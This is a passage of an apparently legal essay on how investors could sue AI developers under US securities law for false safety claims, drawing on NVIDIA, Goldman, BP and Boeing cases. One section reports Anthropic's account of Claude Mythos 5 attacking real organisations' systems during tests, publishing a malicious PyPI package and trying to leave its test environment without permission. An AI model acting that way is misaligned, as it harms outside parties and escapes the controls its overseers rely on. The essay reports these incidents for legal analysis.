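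The NVIDIA case shows how investors can meet this standard with few internal documents. In 2017 and 2018, people who used computers to earn cryptocurrency, known as miners, bought huge numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips. Shareholders worried that this demand would vanish if cryptocurrency prices fell, but the chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly told them that mining was a small part of the business. Prices then fell, and in November 2018 NVIDIA forecast lower revenue. Its shares lost 28.5 per cent in two trading days.

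A trial judge dismissed the investors' suit because it did not adequately allege that anyone knew the statements were false. In *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*, Judge Fletcher (2023), writing for a divided Ninth Circuit panel, revived the claims against Huang and the company. The evidence about Huang's knowledge came largely from former employees, whom the complaint identified only by number and job. A complaint that relies on such confidential witnesses must describe them well enough to show that they were in a position to know, and what they report must itself point to fraud.

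One witness, a senior products director who had met Huang every month, said that Huang went through everyone's sales figures at quarterly meetings and had talked at two of them about miners buying the gaming chips. An account manager in China described the database that recorded these sales. Huang had also boasted to investors about how closely he followed the market.

The equivalent witness at an AI developer would be someone who ran the tests and attended the meeting where executives discussed the results. Few people will have done both. In a suit against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, employees in IT and the supply chain said that work the company attributed to "complex AI software" depended on manual computations. According to Law360, a New York court largely relied on their accounts when it found in January 2025 that the investors had adequately alleged that the company's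 statements were false. GigaCloud later settled for $2.75 million, according to Kessler Topaz's *GigaCloud Technology Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*.

Those employees could see whether people or software did the work, but that alone doesn't show what the executives knew. Goodwin's *Southern District of New York Allows Certain Investor Claims Against UiPath to Survive Dismissal* (2025) describes stronger evidence of an executive's knowledge. Witnesses said that the officer who made the challenged statements about competition had told engineers to help in "responding to Microsoft", and the court accepted this as evidence of scienter. But the judge in the Tesla case gave no weight to a witness who said that the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew Musk was exaggerating, because the account was too vague.

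Witnesses can also back out. A fifth former NVIDIA employee signed a declaration denying some of the statements the investors' lawyers had attributed to him. Fletcher left his account out, and the complaint survived because the other witnesses' accounts were enough. A suit over one safety test might depend on a single witness, and the team that ran the test may be so small that the company can easily guess who talked.

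A witness may also have left the company before the relevant events. The products director left NVIDIA just as the period covered by the suit began, but the court still counted his evidence because Huang's habits were unlikely to have changed. An AI developer may release several models in a year, and someone who left before the company tested a particular model can describe how executives usually handled test results, but not which results they saw for that model.

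### Whistleblowers and the SEC's rewards

Current employees can take what they know to the SEC, and may be able to point to the exact log that contradicts a system card. Since 2010, Congress has let the agency reward people whose original information leads to a successful case in which sanctions exceed $1 million. The reward is between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, which could be a very large sum if the developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

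Shareholders may never hear about a whistleblower's tip to the SEC, because the agency keeps tips confidential. The investors' lawyers usually learn of one only if the agency brings a case or the whistleblower goes public. The whistleblower's reward also depends on what government bodies collect, not on what a class action recovers, so an employee has little financial reason to call the investors' lawyers.

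An SEC case may also come late and prove less than investors need. In May 2022, more than three years after the investors had sued, the agency charged NVIDIA over its disclosures about cryptocurrency mining. NVIDIA paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, and none of the provisions that the SEC used required proof of intent.

### Evidence that others publish

A later system card may correct an earlier one. Massey's corrected injury rates made it easy to show that the original rates were false, and a developer's restated test results would do the same. But a worse result in a newer card may only mean that the test has improved. Congress passed the PSLRA partly to stop plaintiffs from pleading "fraud by hindsight," so investors need evidence that the earlier figure was wrong when the developer published it and that someone at the company knew.

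Outside evaluators can find problems on their own. On 4 August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An evaluator is even more useful to investors if it emails a bad result to the developer before the system card comes out, because the dated email is evidence both that a safety claim was false and that the company knew. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

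Some states now require developers to report serious safety incidents. If investors get to see such a report, they can use it to establish what a model did and when. The report will rarely prove that an earlier claim about testing was false, because a model can pass a properly run test and still cause harm months later.

### Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins

The most detailed evidence may come from the company itself. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to find secret information on a fictional target's computers. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's misconfigured test environment gave them access.

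In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the others. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading, so nobody bought them on an exchange in reliance on either document. But the assessment shows how much a frank account from a listed developer could help investors prove that a safety claim was false and that the company knew.

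In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, and wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based solely on the model's own account. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. When investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated evidence as probably real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

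This is good evidence that the July explanation was overconfident, but weak evidence of fraud. Anthropic says it made the error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it did much of the analysis that undermined the explanation only after giving it. Investors would need a witness who had shown the contrary evidence to an executive before 30 July.

Anthropic's July report said that it had "identified" three incidents. Its first search, which used AI agents, missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The July report remains literally true because it did not say there were only three incidents.

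**The earlier system cards.** In September Anthropic also admitted that its testing before release had given no indication that its models could misbehave this badly. Investors could quote the admission to argue that the system cards gave too favourable a picture. Anthropic's lawyers would quote it to argue that the company did not know how badly the models could misbehave. They would add that earlier cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, such as a model searching for users' passwords and other credentials.

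Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check for behaviour the developer does not want, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

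This passage is probably the most useful one for investors because it describes something Anthropic knew before release. But the difference in test scores was within the usual variation between training runs, and a bad product decision is not fraud. The passage would help investors only if the company had contradicted it, for example by saying that the released version had scored best on every alignment test.

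Anthropic also corrected the assessment itself on 10 September. It had written that PyPI took about 90 minutes to remove the package, but the removal took less than an hour. It had also written that another model penetrated several neighbouring systems, but that model had penetrated only one. Both mistakes made the incidents look worse than they were, so it is hard to explain the mistakes as attempts to deceive investors.

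### When a test result is open to argument

People may disagree about whether a safety claim was false even when they have all the logs. Anthropic did test its models for reckless behaviour, but it had never given them a cybersecurity exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and that they could not solve by permitted means. A statement that it had "tested for recklessness" would still have been true. To sue over that statement, investors would have to argue that it implied a more thorough test than the company ran, and that the company knew this.

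A model may also behave differently when its reasoning identifies the situation as a test. Developers mainly worry that it will behave better, which would make the results too reassuring. During the break-ins, however, the models seem to have behaved worse, because they often treated real systems as part of an exercise and attacked them. Anthropic later simulated parts of these incidents and of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

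| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave its test environment without permission | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 82 per cent is hard to interpret. Anthropic had built a simulation, and in every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The automated system that ran the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises caution about the absolute rates. A defence lawyer could use these limitations to argue that a high score doesn't contradict a statement that the model is safe in ordinary use.

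The newer Mythos 5.1's results depend heavily on which test is used. A developer that reported only the two scores of 0 per cent would be accurate about both tests, so investors would have to argue that the report was a half-truth because it omitted the 33 per cent result.

Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, including how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning. Such disagreement usually helps the company, because an executive who sided with one group of her experts probably believed what she said. Investors have a much better chance if the developer never ran the test, or if it published a different number from the one in its logs.

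### What an outside expert is worth

Investors often hire an expert to fill the gaps in a complaint. In the NVIDIA case they hired Prysm, an economics consultancy, to estimate how much the company had earned from miners. Prysm worked from the outside:

1. It used public data on cryptocurrency networks to measure how much computing power miners had added.
2. It worked out how many chips would supply that power, which came to at least 16.9 million.
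3. It took NVIDIA's share of this market to be 69 per cent, the lowest of three available estimates.
4. It multiplied NVIDIA's share of the chips by the price of a cheap model, less a generous allowance for the retailer's markup.

This gave $1.728 billion over 15 months. NVIDIA had reported $602 million from its special mining chips, so about $1.126 billion seemed to be missing from its account. The Royal Bank of Canada, which had no connection with the investors, had estimated a gap of $1.35 billion over 18 months, or $1.125 billion when scaled down to 15 months.

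The dissenting judge objected that the court had never let allegations of falsity rest mainly on an outside expert without personal knowledge. Fletcher replied that the bank's report, the former employees and the fall in NVIDIA's revenue all supported Prysm, and that the PSLRA does not require an expert to use internal data. The Department of Justice supported the result but stressed that an expert's reputation adds nothing to a bare conclusion. A judge should ask whether the facts in the expert's report would be specific enough if the investors had alleged them directly.

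NVIDIA appealed, but the US Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *NVIDIA v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB* (2024) without deciding how far plaintiffs can rely on experts. The trial court certified a class in March 2025 in its *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2025).

An AI expert could do the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose a developer states in a system card that 50 specialists spent 10,000 hours testing the final version of a model, but it finished training that version only ten days before release. Even working 12 hours a day, 50 people could put in only 6,000 hours in that time. That would be a specific reason to doubt the claim, unlike a professor's opinion that the testing "must have been inadequate."

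Retesting the public model is less promising. Without a witness from inside the company, the expert might prove only that two different tests gave different results.

### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through its people, so courts usually look for an individual who both knew the truth and was responsible for the statement. In the NVIDIA case, two executives had made misleading statements, but the court treated them differently. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, could open the sales database, but no witness said she had looked at the relevant figures, so the claim against her failed. The claim against Jensen Huang, the chief executive, went ahead because he had reviewed sales data in meetings that a witness attended.

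This is a problem for a suit over a system card, which several people often write together. A researcher may know that a test failed while the executive who approves the card does not. If she only had access to a shared folder of results, she would probably be in the same position as Kress. A requirement in the developer's safety framework that she review the results before release would help investors, because she would then have to explain either why she approved the card or why she broke the company's policy.

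Some facts are so prominent that it would be absurd to suggest management didn't know them. Fletcher thought a chief executive unaware of the source of more than a billion dollars in revenue was "unlikely to exist". A failed test that threatened to delay Anthropic's main model might be prominent enough, but one bad result for a minor model at Alphabet probably would not be.

Courts disagree about whether investors can ever show that a company knew its statement was false without identifying a person who knew. When *Tellabs* returned to the federal appeals court in Chicago in 2008, the judges reasoned that if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, somebody who knew the claim was false must have approved the announcement. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that described months of biological testing but had never hired a biologist.

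Another, newer problem with AI developers is that no person may have read the evidence. Anthropic relied on AI models to search and grade its transcripts and could not check all of their output by hand. If only an automated filter has processed a transcript that contradicts a safety claim, it's hard to say that anyone at the company knew about it. Investors could still allege recklessness if somebody had warned executives that the filter missed such transcripts.

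### What independent audits would change

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check developers' safety claims using non-public information, including training records, internal documents and interviews with staff. If an auditor publicly reported that she could not confirm a claim, investors would have a specific, independent reason to call it false without needing a leak. Some laws and voluntary commitments are starting to require audits, but how much the audits would help depends on what the auditors can see and publish.

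The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level depend heavily on what the company gives them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A clean audit at either of those levels would be far from proof that a safety claim is true, but executives accused of fraud could cite it as a reason they believed the claim.

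Audits would probably help investors most in proving that the company knew its claim was false. Under the proposal, the company's board and executives would receive the full report, while the public might get only a summary or a redacted version. If the full report contradicted a system card, executives who had read it could hardly claim ignorance. Investors would still need to learn what was in the report before discovery, because they cannot allege what the executives knew merely by mentioning a report they have not seen. A public summary would largely solve this problem if it listed the claims the auditor had rejected and the date the board received the report.

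Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the break-ins has some of these features. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. If METR disagrees with Anthropic and publishes its reasons, investors will have evidence about what happened from someone other than the company, though not necessarily evidence that anyone lied.

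Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. If a developer kept advertising a lapsed finding, investors could check the claim against the auditor's published conditions. Executives would also know that the finding had lapsed if the auditor had told them.

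## Certifying the class and measuring the loss

Once a judge refuses to dismiss the suit, investors can demand the company's test logs. But they represent only themselves until the judge certifies a class, and Rule 23 requires that the questions they share outweigh those that differ among them. All investors share the questions of whether a system card was false and whether executives knew. Reliance would differ from buyer to buyer, so the class needs the fraud-on-the-market presumption.

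### The presumption and how a company can defeat it

*Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C* (Higginbotham, 2015), an appeal over the oil company's statements before and after the Deepwater Horizon spill, sets out four conditions for the presumption. The false statement must have been public, it must have been material, the shares must have traded in an efficient market, and the investor must have traded after the statement but before the truth came out. Investors can wait until after certification to prove materiality.

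"Efficient" means that the price reacts quickly to public information, not that the price is right. Many judges use five factors from *Cammer v. Bloom*, a 1989 decision by a federal court in New Jersey:

- how heavily the shares trade
- how many analysts follow the company
- whether professional traders stand ready to buy and sell the shares
- whether the company qualifies for a short SEC form that is open only to established filers
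- whether the price has reacted quickly to past news

Alphabet would easily pass the test for market efficiency. Anthropic listed too recently to use the short registration form. In 2006 the federal appeals court in New York held that the market for newly issued shares was not efficient, partly because analysts could not yet publish reports on them. Anthropic could make that argument about investors who bought in its first few days, but the argument will get weaker with every month of trading.

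In *Halliburton II* (2014), the Supreme Court kept the presumption but let companies challenge it before certification. A company can defeat it by showing that the false statement had no price impact, meaning that it did not affect the share price. According to Willamette Law Online's *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), a later opinion makes the company carry the burden of persuasion on this point, with six justices joining that part of the opinion and three declining. Investors should therefore win a close case.

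Most system cards appear to have no price impact. If investors already expect a new model to pass its safety tests, the developer's announcement that it passed should not move the share price. Investors who sue therefore argue that the statement kept the price from falling, a theory that lawyers call inflation maintenance. Under this theory, the drop in price when the truth comes out measures how much the statement had been holding the price up.

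### When the news does not match the statement

That reasoning works only if the news corrects the statement. The Second Circuit's *Ark. Tchr. Ret. Sys. v. Goldman Sachs Grp., Inc.* (2023) illustrates this with the example of a carmaker. If the carmaker says that its best-selling car passed every safety test, and investors later learn that the car failed several crash tests, the news directly negates the statement. But if the carmaker had said only that it strives to make its cars roadworthy and has an elaborate testing protocol, news of the failed tests would not show that it had no protocol or wasn't trying. The same news and the same fall in the share price would then be much weaker evidence that the statement had propped up the price.

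The Goldman investors sued over vaguer statements. The bank had told shareholders that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund had helped choose the assets and was betting against the investment. Goldman's shares fell from $184.27 to $160.70, or about 13 per cent, and fell twice more on news of other investigations. The bank paid $550 million to settle with the SEC, and its shareholders claimed losses of more than $13 billion.

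In 2021, the Supreme Court held that a mismatch between a general statement and specific news makes it less likely that the news corrected the statement. It sent the Goldman case back to the trial judge, who certified the class for the third time. The Second Circuit then reversed him. He had asked how the share price would have reacted if Goldman had disclosed the details of its misconduct. The appeals court said he should have asked how it would have reacted to a truthful statement as general as the one Goldman made.

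This rule would greatly help a developer that says "we have a rigorous testing process". The judge would have to ask how the shares would have reacted to the statement "our testing process is not always rigorous". That statement would probably have moved the price much less than the news that the company had skipped its biological weapons tests and that its managers had joked about it by email. Shareholders would find it even harder to base a claim on "safety is our priority".

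An earlier case against Barclays is an example of a good match. The bank had assured investors that one of its trading platforms protected them from aggressive traders. New York's attorney general then sued over many of the same statements, alleging that the protections did not exist. The Second Circuit calls this an easy case. The AI equivalent would be an official complaint that quotes a sentence from a system card and identifies the test that never took place.

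General statements can sometimes suffice if investors themselves connect them to the later bad news. In a case against the casino company Wynn Resorts, a Nevada trial judge accepted that general denials of misconduct matched later news of sexual harassment, because the press and investors had immediately linked the two. The Second Circuit mentions this ruling without endorsing it. If analysts had long cited a developer's safety reputation as a reason to buy, and cut their price targets when the missing tests came to light, investors would have similar evidence. Goldman's shareholders had only commentary on conflicts of interest in general, which did not suggest that anyone had relied on the bank's own statements about them.

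Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the firm that represented Goldman, describes the decision as a roadmap for defending "event-driven" suits, in which shareholders sue after something goes wrong and look for an earlier statement that the event contradicts. The firm is not a neutral source, but a suit after an AI accident would probably take this form. The Supreme Court's ruling binds courts in California, but the Second Circuit's does not. These suits can also be slow. The Goldman shareholders filed their complaint in July 2011 and lost class certification in August 2023. On that timetable, a suit over a 2026 model would still be going in 2038.

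### If the market already knew

A company can also argue that the truth was already public, so its false claim could not have inflated the share price. Anthropic could cite much of what its critics have published in making this defence. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

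The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the company's branding ahead of its IPO. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and people who want AI built as fast as possible. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). An investor who bought that week would struggle to claim that nobody had questioned Anthropic's safety record.

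Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Fortune (2026) reports that several researchers have publicly left AI companies in recent years with warnings of catastrophe, although most earlier criticism was aimed at OpenAI.

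Goldman tried a version of this defence. Its expert found 36 dates before the SEC's complaint on which the press had discussed the bank's conflicts of interest, and Goldman's shares had not fallen significantly on any of them. He concluded that investors did not care about the conflicts and that the later fall was a reaction to the SEC's case. The trial judge rejected this because the SEC had quoted internal emails and memos and was more credible than a newspaper, and because Goldman's denials had softened the earlier reports. The Second Circuit upheld him on this point, even though it decertified the class.

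For a specific claim about a test, the MisAnthropic Statement resembles those 36 reports. It shows that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but not whether a particular evaluation took place. Anthropic's September answer also weakens the defence, because a company that publicly denied its critics' accusations, and cited its testing in doing so, cannot easily argue later that investors should have believed the critics.

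General claims are more exposed. If a shareholder sued over a slogan about putting safety first, Anthropic's lawyers could say that the signatories had published the opposite in equally general terms and people bought the shares anyway. The Second Circuit wants judges to make a similar comparison, but it can't be done properly here because the signatories' statement came out before trading began, so there was no earlier market price to compare. If critics publish something similar next year and the shares don't move, the company will have much better evidence.

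The defence is strongest where the critics describe a public fact. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anyone who bought shares in November and claims to have relied on those commitments would have to explain why the price still reflected them nine months after Anthropic dropped them.

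### From a fall in the price to a sum of money

In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying too much for a share is not in itself a loss, because the buyer could resell it at the same inflated price. She loses money only if the truth comes out while she still holds the share and the price falls as a result. The Court added that a price may fall for many other reasons, including changes in the economy or news about the industry, and that securities law does not insure investors against those declines.

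Economists separate the causes with an event study. They estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market and the industry, using a period without unusual news. They then predict how the shares would have moved on the day of the disclosure, and check whether the actual movement differed from the prediction by more than the shares' ordinary random variation.

Suppose a listed developer's shares fall from $100 to $88 on the day a newspaper reveals that the company never ran several tests described in a system card. Shares in other AI companies also fell that day, which accounts for $4 of the drop and leaves $8, or 8 per cent, unexplained. If the company's unexplained daily moves are typically about 2 per cent, a fall of 8 per cent is very unlikely to be chance. If they are typically 5 per cent, which is possible for a newly listed AI company, the same fall would not pass the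 usual test of statistical significance, and the investors might have no case.

The company also announced that morning that it had lost a large customer. An event study cannot separate the effects of two pieces of company news released together, so each side's experts must use analysts' reports or valuation models, and they will disagree. If the judge or jury accepts that the lost customer explains $3 of the price drop, the investors are left with $5 a share.

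They then need to know how many shares this applies to. Someone who bought and sold before the newspaper story generally has no loss, because they sold at an inflated price as well as buying at one. If class members bought 300 million shares after the false statement and still held them when the story came out, the damages are 300 million × $5, or $1.5 billion, and each $1 of disagreement between the experts changes that total by $300 million.

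The PSLRA may reduce this. Damages cannot exceed the difference between what an investor paid and the average price over the 90 days that begin when the correct information comes out. If the shares recover and average $97 over that period, an investor who paid $100 can recover at most $3. If everyone paid $100, the total falls to $900 million. In practice people pay different prices, and the cap affects them very differently:

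| Price paid | Loss from the false statement | Most that the cap allows | Damages per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | $5 | $8 | $5 |
| $100 | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| $96 | $5 | Nothing | Nothing |

These figures are for investors who kept their shares for the full 90 days. If an investor sells sooner, the average runs only to the day of the sale, so someone who paid $100 and sold at $88 on the first day could still recover the full $5.

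The cap is harsh on shareholders in a volatile industry because it uses the raw share price. In the example, the expert had to exclude the $4 of the price drop that tracked the sector, which reduced the damages. But if the whole sector then rallies, the 90-day average still includes that rise. A developer that lied about its tests could owe its shareholders much less because a rival released an impressive model a month later and investors became keener on AI.

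Very few cases reach a jury, and settlements usually recover a single-digit percentage of the damages that the investors' experts estimate. If this case settled for 5 per cent of $900 million, the company would pay $45 million, or 15 cents a share before lawyers' fees.

### When a disaster reveals the truth

In the example, a newspaper reveals the missing tests before anyone gets hurt. Investors may instead learn of a safety failure from an accident, as they did in the BP case. In April 2010 an explosion at a well in the Gulf of Mexico caused an 87-day spill of about five million barrels of oil. Shareholders asked the court to certify two classes, one for people who bought shares before the explosion and one for people who bought them afterwards.

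The first group argued that BP had exaggerated its progress on safety after an earlier refinery explosion and had falsely claimed it could deal with a large spill. They wanted compensation for the fall in the share price after the disaster. The second group argued that BP had told the public that about 5,000 barrels a day were leaking when its internal estimates were much higher.

The trial judge certified only the second class, and the appeals court agreed. Higginbotham explains the problem with the first class using two imaginary investors. In the example, BP says the risk of a major spill is 0.5 per cent when it is really 2 per cent. A pension fund whose rules forbid risks above 1 per cent would not have bought the shares if it had known. A bolder fund would still have bought them, at a slightly lower price. The pension fund may deserve compensation for the whole fall in the share price,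 but the same compensation would be a windfall for the bolder fund, which was willing to take the risk. The investors' model could not distinguish the two kinds of buyer, so the judge could not award the whole class the same measure of damages.

Suppose a disaster would cut a $100 share to $50. A 0.5 per cent chance of losing $50 reduces the value of the share by 25 cents, and a 2 per cent chance reduces it by $1. An investor who believed the chance was 0.5 per cent when it was 2 per cent therefore overpaid by about 75 cents. Over 300 million shares, the overpayment comes to $225 million, while the full fall would be $15 billion. The Southern District of Texas (2014), which refused to certify the first class, objected that the investors' method gave them the full value of the fall when BP had only understated a known risk.

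Higginbotham also thought the first group had undermined its own claim to the presumption of reliance, which assumes that investors care about the price. These investors were saying they would have sold because of the risk itself, whatever it did to the price.

The second class had a simpler theory, that BP's understatement of the leak kept its share price too high and the price fell as people learned how much oil was escaping. The investors' expert, Chad Coffman, identified six dates on which news corrected that understatement. Some looked doubtful, including the day BP's board met to discuss alternatives to paying a dividend. The court left the dispute over those dates for later, because the answer would be the same for every class member and Coffman could remove any date that failed.

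This is discouraging for AI safety claims. False test results typically understate a risk, so people who bought before an accident are in the position of BP's first class. They may still be able to recover the small amount they overpaid. Higginbotham accepted that even the bolder fund would be entitled to that amount, but the trial judge had refused to let the investors try again with a new damages model. A developer's statements after an accident are easier to sue over. If a developer announced that its AI model had broken into three companies' systems when its logs showed thirty, buyers who relied on the lower number would be much more like BP's second class.

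### The Boeing suits

Coffman was also the investors' expert in a case against Boeing, the most important recent test of class actions over safety claims. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off, and Boeing's shares fell 8 per cent on the next trading day. Investors sued over 40 statements from the previous three years, such as "Safety is, simply put, our highest priority". A judge in Virginia refused to dismiss the case and certified a class.

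In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the certification in *Office of the General Treasurer v. The Boeing Company* (available on FindLaw). The judges relied on *Comcast v. Behrend*, a 2013 antitrust case in which the Supreme Court held that a damages method must measure only the losses caused by the wrong the plaintiffs allege. Coffman had described several methods he might use but had not chosen one, and the investors had not decided whether Boeing's statements had raised its share price or only kept it from falling.

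Less than a week after the trial judge certified the class, Coffman chose to measure the inflation as a percentage of the share price rather than a fixed number of dollars. He estimated that the false statements had kept Boeing's shares at least 9.58 per cent too high throughout the three years. In the invented example, an investor who bought earlier at $60 would have overpaid by $5 under a fixed-dollar method, but by only $3 if the inflation was always 5 per cent. For an AI company whose share price doubles in a year, the choice of method could change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

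The Fourth Circuit also rejected the fixed percentage. The 40 statements concerned manufacturing, company culture, production rates and compliance with regulators, and the judges thought it speculative that all of them had the same effect on the share price for three years. Investors in an AI company would have the same difficulty if they sued over every reassuring remark its executives had made since 2023. They would do better to base their claim on one system card and one revelation that contradicts it.

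Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Litigation* (2026) calls it a potentially significant hurdle and points to hints of a split between the appeals courts. BFA Law, which represents investors, replies that courts have repeatedly accepted the standard method, including in another case against Boeing. The investors have some reason to complain that the Fourth Circuit asked for a detailed method very early. But they could have met much of the court's objection if Coffman had chosen a method before certification instead of a few days afterwards.

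The other class covers investors who sued over the two crashes of 2018 and 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* reports that the shares fell 6.8 per cent, or about $25, on the day in October 2019 when the *New York Times* published a story that included a Boeing employee's text messages. The trial judge certified the class, and Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, agreed in May to review that decision. A group of funds is pursuing its own claims in Illinois. *Boeing Must Face Trimmed 737 Max Securities Fraud Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the judge let the funds sue over certain statements made after the crashes, but not over the 2024 blowout.

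| Suit | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Class over the 2018 and 2019 crashes (Illinois) | Seventh Circuit agreed in May 2026 to review the class |
| Funds' suit over the 737 MAX (Illinois) | Trimmed claims went forward in 2026, without the 2024 blowout |
| Class over the 2024 blowout (Virginia) | Fourth Circuit reversed certification in July 2026; investors asked for a rehearing |

Mealey's *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision* (2026) reported on 10 September that the investors, in their request for a rehearing, called the ruling extreme and warned that it would upend class actions in the circuit. The Seventh Circuit's decision may matter more for AI cases, because the story with the text messages resembles the leak of emails or test logs that investors in an AI developer would hope for.

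### What the share price leaves out

Investors can recover only the money a lie cost them, which may have little to do with how dangerous the lie was. The second class of BP investors could seek compensation for overpaying for their shares, but not for the oil on Alabama's beaches.

The law also depends on investors caring about the false claim. Suppose a developer skips two months of safety tests and releases its model before its rivals do. When the truth comes out, investors may decide that the early launch was worth more than the tests. If the shares don't fall, there is no loss, and if they rise, the company has evidence that its false claim was not propping up the price. This holds however much danger the untested model posed to everyone else.

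Investors have cared about safety at other companies when failures were expensive. Boeing's shareholders, for example, had good reason to want the truth about the 737 MAX. After the crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft, and Airbus's share of the market for large commercial airliners rose from 45.3 per cent in 2018 to 62.5 per cent in 2019. Boeing later agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Department of Justice and paid the SEC $200 million.

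A missing test at an AI developer will have a similar effect only if it could lose the company money, for example because customers leave, a regulator can take the model off the market, or courts make the company pay the people it harms. When those pressures are weaker, the share price falls less and a securities suit is worth less, so class actions are likely to be weakest where government oversight is weakest.

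## Suing over safety statements in an IPO prospectus

Investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 over a false safety claim in a company's prospectus without proving scienter or loss causation. But the Act covers far fewer statements than Rule 10b-5, and many shareholders cannot use it.

Anthropic's prospectus is the obvious one to test with this kind of suit. The company filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and sold shares at $83 each the following month. Nobody has shown that any safety statement in the prospectus is false.

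### Whom investors can sue

Section 11 applies to the registration statement, which consists mostly of the prospectus, as it stood when it took effect. Investors can sue if it misstated a material fact, or left out one that readers needed to understand the rest correctly or that the law required the company to include. Under Rule 10b-5, private investors cannot sue over the omission of a legally required fact unless it made another statement misleading. SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the main risks of buying the shares, so a developer might be liable under Section 11 for leaving out a failed test that could force it to withdraw its main model, even if the prospectus didn't mention testing.

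The company is liable even if everyone who worked on the prospectus was honest. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called this liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements." If a contractor's spreadsheet mistake put a wrong test result in it, investors would only have to show that the result was wrong and that the error was material.

They can also sue everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, and the underwriters, which are the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among these banks. Section 15 extends liability to people who control a liable company, unless they had no reason to know the relevant facts. Anthropic's co-founders would be natural defendants because they jointly hold 50.1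 per cent of the votes on most matters.

Every defendant except the company has a due-diligence defence. Directors and banks escape liability if they prove that, after a reasonable investigation, they had good grounds to believe the statements and did believe them. The classic case is *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), about a builder of bowling alleys that went bankrupt soon after selling bonds. A federal judge in New York held the underwriters liable because they had asked the managers questions and accepted the answers without checking them against the company's records. He also held liable a director who had joined the board only about a month before the sale.

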